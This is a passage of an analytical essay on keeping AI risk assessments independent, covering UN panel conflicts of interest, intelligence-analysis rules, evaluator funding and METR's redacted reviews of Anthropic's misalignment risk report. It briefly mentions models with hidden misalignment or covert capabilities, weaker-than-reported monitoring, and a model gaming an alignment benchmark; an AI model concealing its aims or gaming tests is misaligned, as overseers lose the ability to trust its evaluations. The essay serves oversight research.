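The UN relies generally on disclosure to protect the panel's independence. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a blog essay on overlapping advisory roles, views the arrangement favorably, noting that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed remedies, including recusal,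 where necessary. This is better than a promise alone, but readers still have to trust the check because they cannot see its results. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, puts individual members' disclosure forms in a searchable database.

Some of the vagueness comes from the founding resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states decides those rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Member states were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN's technology office, which has its own policy mandate. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, though the UN says the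 secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

Ties to industry are easier to see because some panel members work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab among the members.

The best-documented overlap on the safety side concerns Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Kahl traced his roles through British public records. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute he founded, to support that work. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British fund for safety research with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners. The fund supports 60 projects, and he leads one of them at LawZero,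 a nonprofit he also founded, with a grant of up to £697,756.

In October 2026, a question in the House of Lords covered the board's part in funding decisions, its members' declared interests and any recusals. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", but did not address the declarations or recusals. Kahl treats this omission as a question for the institutions, not an allegation against Bengio. That seems right, since the records show how the roles overlap but not that a grant affected the content of any report.

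### Money that rewards reassurance and money that rewards alarm

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that AI providers have spent heavily for years to set up think tanks and "capture academia" as an indirect way to influence the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. It therefore thinks the European Commission will find it impossible to manage conflicts of interest on the panel of experts that advises it on the Act. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI firms capture regulation and found that influence over public narratives and knowledge was one of the two most common kinds of mechanism. One common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation.

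Excluding everyone with a tie to industry would rule out many of the people who understand the largest models, because they have worked for the companies or taken their money. Kahl responds to worries of this sort by saying that "concentrated expertise and credible safeguards can coexist." ICCL's argument is strongest where disclosure is the only safeguard, since an assessor who declares a tie still has it.

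Safety philanthropy faces the opposite charge. A foundation that exists to reduce a catastrophic danger will tend to fund researchers who think the danger is real, and researchers who want another grant have a reason not to conclude that it is small. Tucker and colleagues come close to making this charge against the UN panel's members. They object that the panel emphasized catastrophic risk and treated the harms of existing systems thinly, an emphasis that matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, and they write that the missing funding details are "not evidence of capture". A defender could add that people who study catastrophic risk often do so because they think it matters most, so an honest report might have the same emphasis. Either explanation is possible, because the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics.

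Philanthropic grants also give the donor less control than credits from a technology provider do. When Adan and colleagues scored evaluation projects, they counted a grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. A grant recipient can therefore publish an unwelcome result and keep the money, at least until the grant comes up for renewal.

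A donor's identity is a poor guide to whether the donor would favor alarm or reassurance. A company could profit from alarm about future AI systems, because a warning that they will be enormously powerful also advertises them. The same company could still want reassurance about the system it sells today. This also complicates Ahmed's accusation, because someone who financed OpenAI or Anthropic might gain from either message.

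### How honest estimates add up to a slanted one

A funder can slant the overall picture without changing anyone's conclusion, by hiring assessors whose views it already knows or publishing only some of their results. Each assessor can still be honest. To see how large this selection effect can be, suppose five careful assessors put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%.

| Estimates published | Average | Median |
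| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 9.8% | 5% |
| Lowest three (1, 3, 5) | 3% | 3% |
| Highest three (5, 10, 30) | 15% | 10% |

Someone who saw only the three highest estimates would think the risk was five times as great as someone who saw only the three lowest would. Nobody altered a number, and the 5% estimate appears in both sets. Comparing drafts would not expose the problem, because no draft changed.

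Readers can recover some of the missing information if they know how many estimates there were and whether the publisher left out the highest or the lowest. Suppose they see 1%, 3% and 5% and know that two higher estimates exist. Each missing estimate is between 5% and 100%, so the average of all five is between 3.8% and 41.8%. If they instead see 5%, 10% and 30% and know that two lower estimates exist, each missing estimate is between 0% and 5%, and the average is between 9% and 11%. When most estimates are low, hiding the high ones therefore leaves readers much less certain of the average than hiding the low ones. In both cases, readers can still tell that the median is 5%.

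The full average can also mislead, because one assessor's 30% estimate accounts for most of it. Without that estimate, the average falls to 4.75%. If the assessor made a mistake, leaving the estimate out would improve the summary, so readers need the reasons behind an outlying estimate as well as the number.

Selection is harder to detect when it happens at hiring, because the people left out never write their estimates. The UN chose its 40 panel members from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly asked for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by geography and gender, and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It did not ask for a range of views on how dangerous AI is, so a panel could meet every criterion and still lean one way. Applicants also select themselves, since people alarmed by AI are probably more likely to make a career of studying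 its risks. In its report the panel noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can infer that the members disagreed, but not whether the dissenters thought the risks were higher or lower than the report suggests.

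## Protecting an assessment's independence from commission to publication

Disclosure lets readers see who might pressure an assessor, but the assessor still has to resist that pressure. For three decades, US intelligence agencies have had rules meant to help analysts do so, and senior officials have strained those rules twice since 2020.

### The rules US intelligence agencies adopted

In October 1992, a year after the Gates hearings, Congress wrote into law that national intelligence should be "timely, objective, independent of political considerations, and based upon all sources available". A later director could have dropped Gates's own eight remedies but not this legal requirement, although the provision included no procedure for meeting it.

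The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 added procedures for intelligence analysis after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraqi weapons. Section 1017 requires the director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, or testing other readings of the evidence. Section 1019 repeats the 1992 standard for finished reports and also requires proper tradecraft. Section 1020, the legal basis for the analytic ombudsperson, requires the director to appoint a person who can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into bias or politicization.

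Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director's office updated in 2015, turns the law into working rules. Analysts may not shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. They must state their confidence, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgment has changed or stayed the same since the last report. With that explanation, even outsiders who can't see the drafts can ask whether a conclusion changed without new evidence.

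All of these arrangements depend on the director, who is a political appointee and who also picks the ombudsperson.

### Zulauf's inquiry into the 2020 election analysis

In late 2020, Barry Zulauf investigated the people he worked for after analysts complained about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese threats to that year's election. Everyone who spoke to him had gone to a manager first, almost always without result. They then went to the ombudspersons in their own agencies, three of whom took the matter to Zulauf. He and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, read the published analysis, interviewed analysts and leaders, and compared officials' public statements with the written record.

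On January 6, 2021, he reported to the Senate intelligence committee that there had been real attempts to politicize the work, as well as a widespread perception that it was politicized. Officials in the director's office had misrepresented the agencies' conclusions. He also found a slant in the opposite direction among some China analysts, who had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and did not want to support them.

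Zulauf and Rapetti told the director, John Ratcliffe, in person that he and other leaders had violated the law and the directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket. By Zulauf's account, Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged, and his successor, Avril Haines, accepted its findings.

So the procedure worked, but it depended on analysts willing to risk their careers, an ombudsperson willing to lose his job, and a director who chose not to interfere. The letter also reached the Senate two months after the election, too late for voters and officials to use a corrected account of the threats to the vote.

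### The removals of 2025

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, removed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, after the council's unwelcome finding on Venezuela and the gang Tren de Aragua. Her office said she did so to end politicization.

Under the rules, the finding stood, and the document recorded a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States. But the rules did not protect the jobs of the people responsible for the document, and Gabbard herself had the legal duty to keep analysis independent.

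Betts rejects her explanation. He grants that intelligence staff sometimes lapse, but thinks that "abusive politicization by the Trump side" far outweighs those lapses, and he fears that the administration will replace disagreeable professionals with "pliant team players". The timing of a dismissal can't prove its motive. Still, anyone who believed the council had slanted its work could have pointed to the passages that went beyond the evidence, and the 2004 law provides for an inquiry to test such a charge. Dismissal leaves the charge untested and shows the remaining analysts which conclusion could get them dismissed too.

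Betts suggests that a future president could choose top intelligence managers from the career staff, pick a director from the other party, or give the director a fixed term like the FBI director's. The fixed term looks like the weakest of these, since President Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his ten-year term as FBI director. Betts doubts that any reform will last while American politics stays so polarized.

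### Who chooses the AI assessor, and who pays

An AI company that can choose its evaluator has less need to pressure one. Kalkar and colleagues compare the current market for AI evaluations to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could take them to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient.

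Under one proposal, companies would pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. The law would require companies to pay fees into a pooled fund, as US public companies already do for the body that oversees their auditors. A separately governed administrator would then assign a licensed evaluator, using competitive bids or rotation. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The fund would pay the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, such as completing data collection or delivering the final assessment. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favorable result. They would also earn nothing extra for finding more failures, because that would give them a motive to exaggerate.

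*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes milder measures for now: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

For individual evaluators, the main proposals concern conflicts of interest. AEF-1, Conrad Stosz and colleagues' 2025 standard for third-party AI evaluations, relies on evaluators disclosing their conflicts. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the Stosz group's rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity, and would also bar evaluators from selling repair or advisory services to the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar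 condition, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

An equity ban is cheap and easy to check, but it does not cover an evaluator who hopes the company will hire them next year. Kalkar and colleagues' wording also leaves out someone who owns shares in a competitor and would gain from a harsh finding.

The pooled fund deals with the larger problem, but most of the bodies it would need do not exist. The state laws passed so far are less complete. California enacted a licensing scheme for evaluators in September 2026 but does not require any developer to use a licensed evaluator. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. A fund administrator would also be an attractive target for political pressure. If a politician can dismiss the administrator at will,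 as Gabbard dismissed the heads of the council, the fund would only replace pressure from the company with pressure from the government. There may also be little choice of evaluators, because the qualified group is small and overlaps with the companies' own staff and contractors.

### Access and editing in METR's review of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how much an assessment depends on the terms the evaluator gets.

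Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument consisted of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit most of the harm if Anthropic was wrong about that.

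In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

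A reader who learned only that METR agreed would miss the most important part, which is why the risk is low. If good safeguards keep it low, the next model may be safe too, as long as the safeguards keep up. But if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the finding will stop being reassuring as they improve, and Anthropic's methods might not detect when that happens.

The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but the omission made the public report more reassuring than the full one, and outsiders could not have corrected for it by reading more carefully.

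The terms of METR's review let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. The published review contains criticism, which is decent evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its rights in this case. A veto is still a bad term, because reviewers know about it while they write, which invites soft politicization, and because readers may never learn that a blocked review existed. If each review were listed publicly before the work started, readers could at least see which ones were missing.

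The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but not whether the company had described that evidence correctly. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on a four-level scale. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the top level could they rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

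### Deeper access and thinner publication

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The first results came in November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive non-public data, and Anthropic had the right to redact any of it from the published text. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

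That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone worried about the pace of AI development. But the redactions also mean that the evaluators now know more than they did in October while readers can check less. One useful protection was that METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. But that pilot dealt with the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, and evidence about research speed may be more valuable to rivals.

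Brinsa (2026) describes a case where the private text differed from the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the November assessment. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

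The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But few readers would have taken it to mean "about two, possibly more", and Directive 203 would have required an intelligence analyst to state that uncertainty. That uncertainty matters because the July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought this plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low.

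Comparing versions can expose this kind of softening, and METR has shown how to publish such a comparison. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report: the original and an update that accounted for changes METR expected the company to make. An appendix to each explained how the two differed. Readers could see what had changed and why, whereas the senators in the Gates hearings had to reconstruct this from old drafts and memories.

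Betts argues that greater secrecy would make intelligence disputes more civilized, because leaders can tolerate internal dissent more easily when it doesn't leak to their opponents. This argument against publication works only if someone inside can act on the dissent. A president's advisers can read a classified footnote, but most of the people exposed to an AI system's risks work outside the company that built it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company and an oversight body would receive the full findings, regulators and courts would get them where action was needed, and the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limits. An evaluator denied necessary evidence could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

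### Recording dissent and hearing complaints

Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes between a company and its evaluator visible in the assessment record. Disagreements among the evaluators themselves should be visible too. Brinsa reports that "most" METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Reporting "most" is better than claiming a false consensus, but a dissenting footnote in an intelligence assessment would also give the minority's view and its reasons. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Claude. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace recorded dissent, because Anthropic trained Claude.

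AI assessors have few places to complain if someone softens their work. The AI industry has no equivalent of the analytic ombudsperson, and the nearest legal protection is for whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a substantial danger or a violation of the act. It also requires these developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

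This helps with the worst cases, but Zulauf's analysts would have struggled to use it because they were complaining about slanted wording, which is seldom a substantial danger in itself. Because the act covers employees, evaluators from an outside organization may have employee-like access to a company without an employee's protection.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbors that would protect outsiders from lawsuits over good-faith safety research and auditing. To avoid a gap in liability, the protection would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further and make licensed evaluators immune from suit except for willful misconduct. That would embolden honest critics, but it would also protect careless evaluators, including those who offer assurances of safety without checking properly.

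### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An assessment can stay independent from commission to publication and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most direct evidence on this. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

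Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so the 86% would include cases where a developer quietly fixed a flaw as well as cases where it did nothing. Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly, such as not wanting to advertise their weaknesses. The figure does show how rarely an outsider can confirm that a warning had any effect. Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he had already taken a position in favor of stronger outside scrutiny, but anyone can check the coding of responses against the companies' published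 statements.

Other industries require companies to respond to findings. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal duties to respond, repair and verify the repair. A duty to reply in writing to each serious finding would be a modest start. The company could still disagree, as a president may disregard an intelligence estimate, but it would be clear whether anyone had read the finding.

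### What independence costs

An assessor who refuses a company's money, confidentiality terms and office passes gains independence but may be able to test only the public product. METR's better-informed November work required closer involvement with Anthropic, and evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and company employees already move in the same social and professional circles. The risk seems worth taking for questions that can't be answered without internal evidence, such as how well a company monitors its own models, as long as other assessors remain outside the company.

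Independence also can't make up for a missing method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science of how humans might lose control of AI can support it. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the test. Auditors therefore have to rely on judgment, which may still be a guess even when it is independent. Cotra proposes making the evidence more transparent, which is hard to reconcile with redactions like those of November.

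Political and ideological conflicts of interest are the hardest to handle. An evaluator can declare shares, but has nothing as definite to declare after ten years of believing that AI will probably kill everyone, or that such fears are absurd. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to hold such views but ask them not to let those views decide the result in advance. They concede that nobody yet knows how to measure these conflicts. Making evaluators declare their beliefs could do harm, because a government that wanted compliant evaluators could use the declarations to select people by their opinions.

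Constraining how evaluators work is safer than screening them for their beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their question, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and to document and justify every later change. This would make it harder for an evaluator who expects catastrophe to keep adding tests until one looks frightening, or for one who expects safety to stop at the first good result. Evaluators could still choose a question that suits their views, so someone with different views should review the plan before testing starts.
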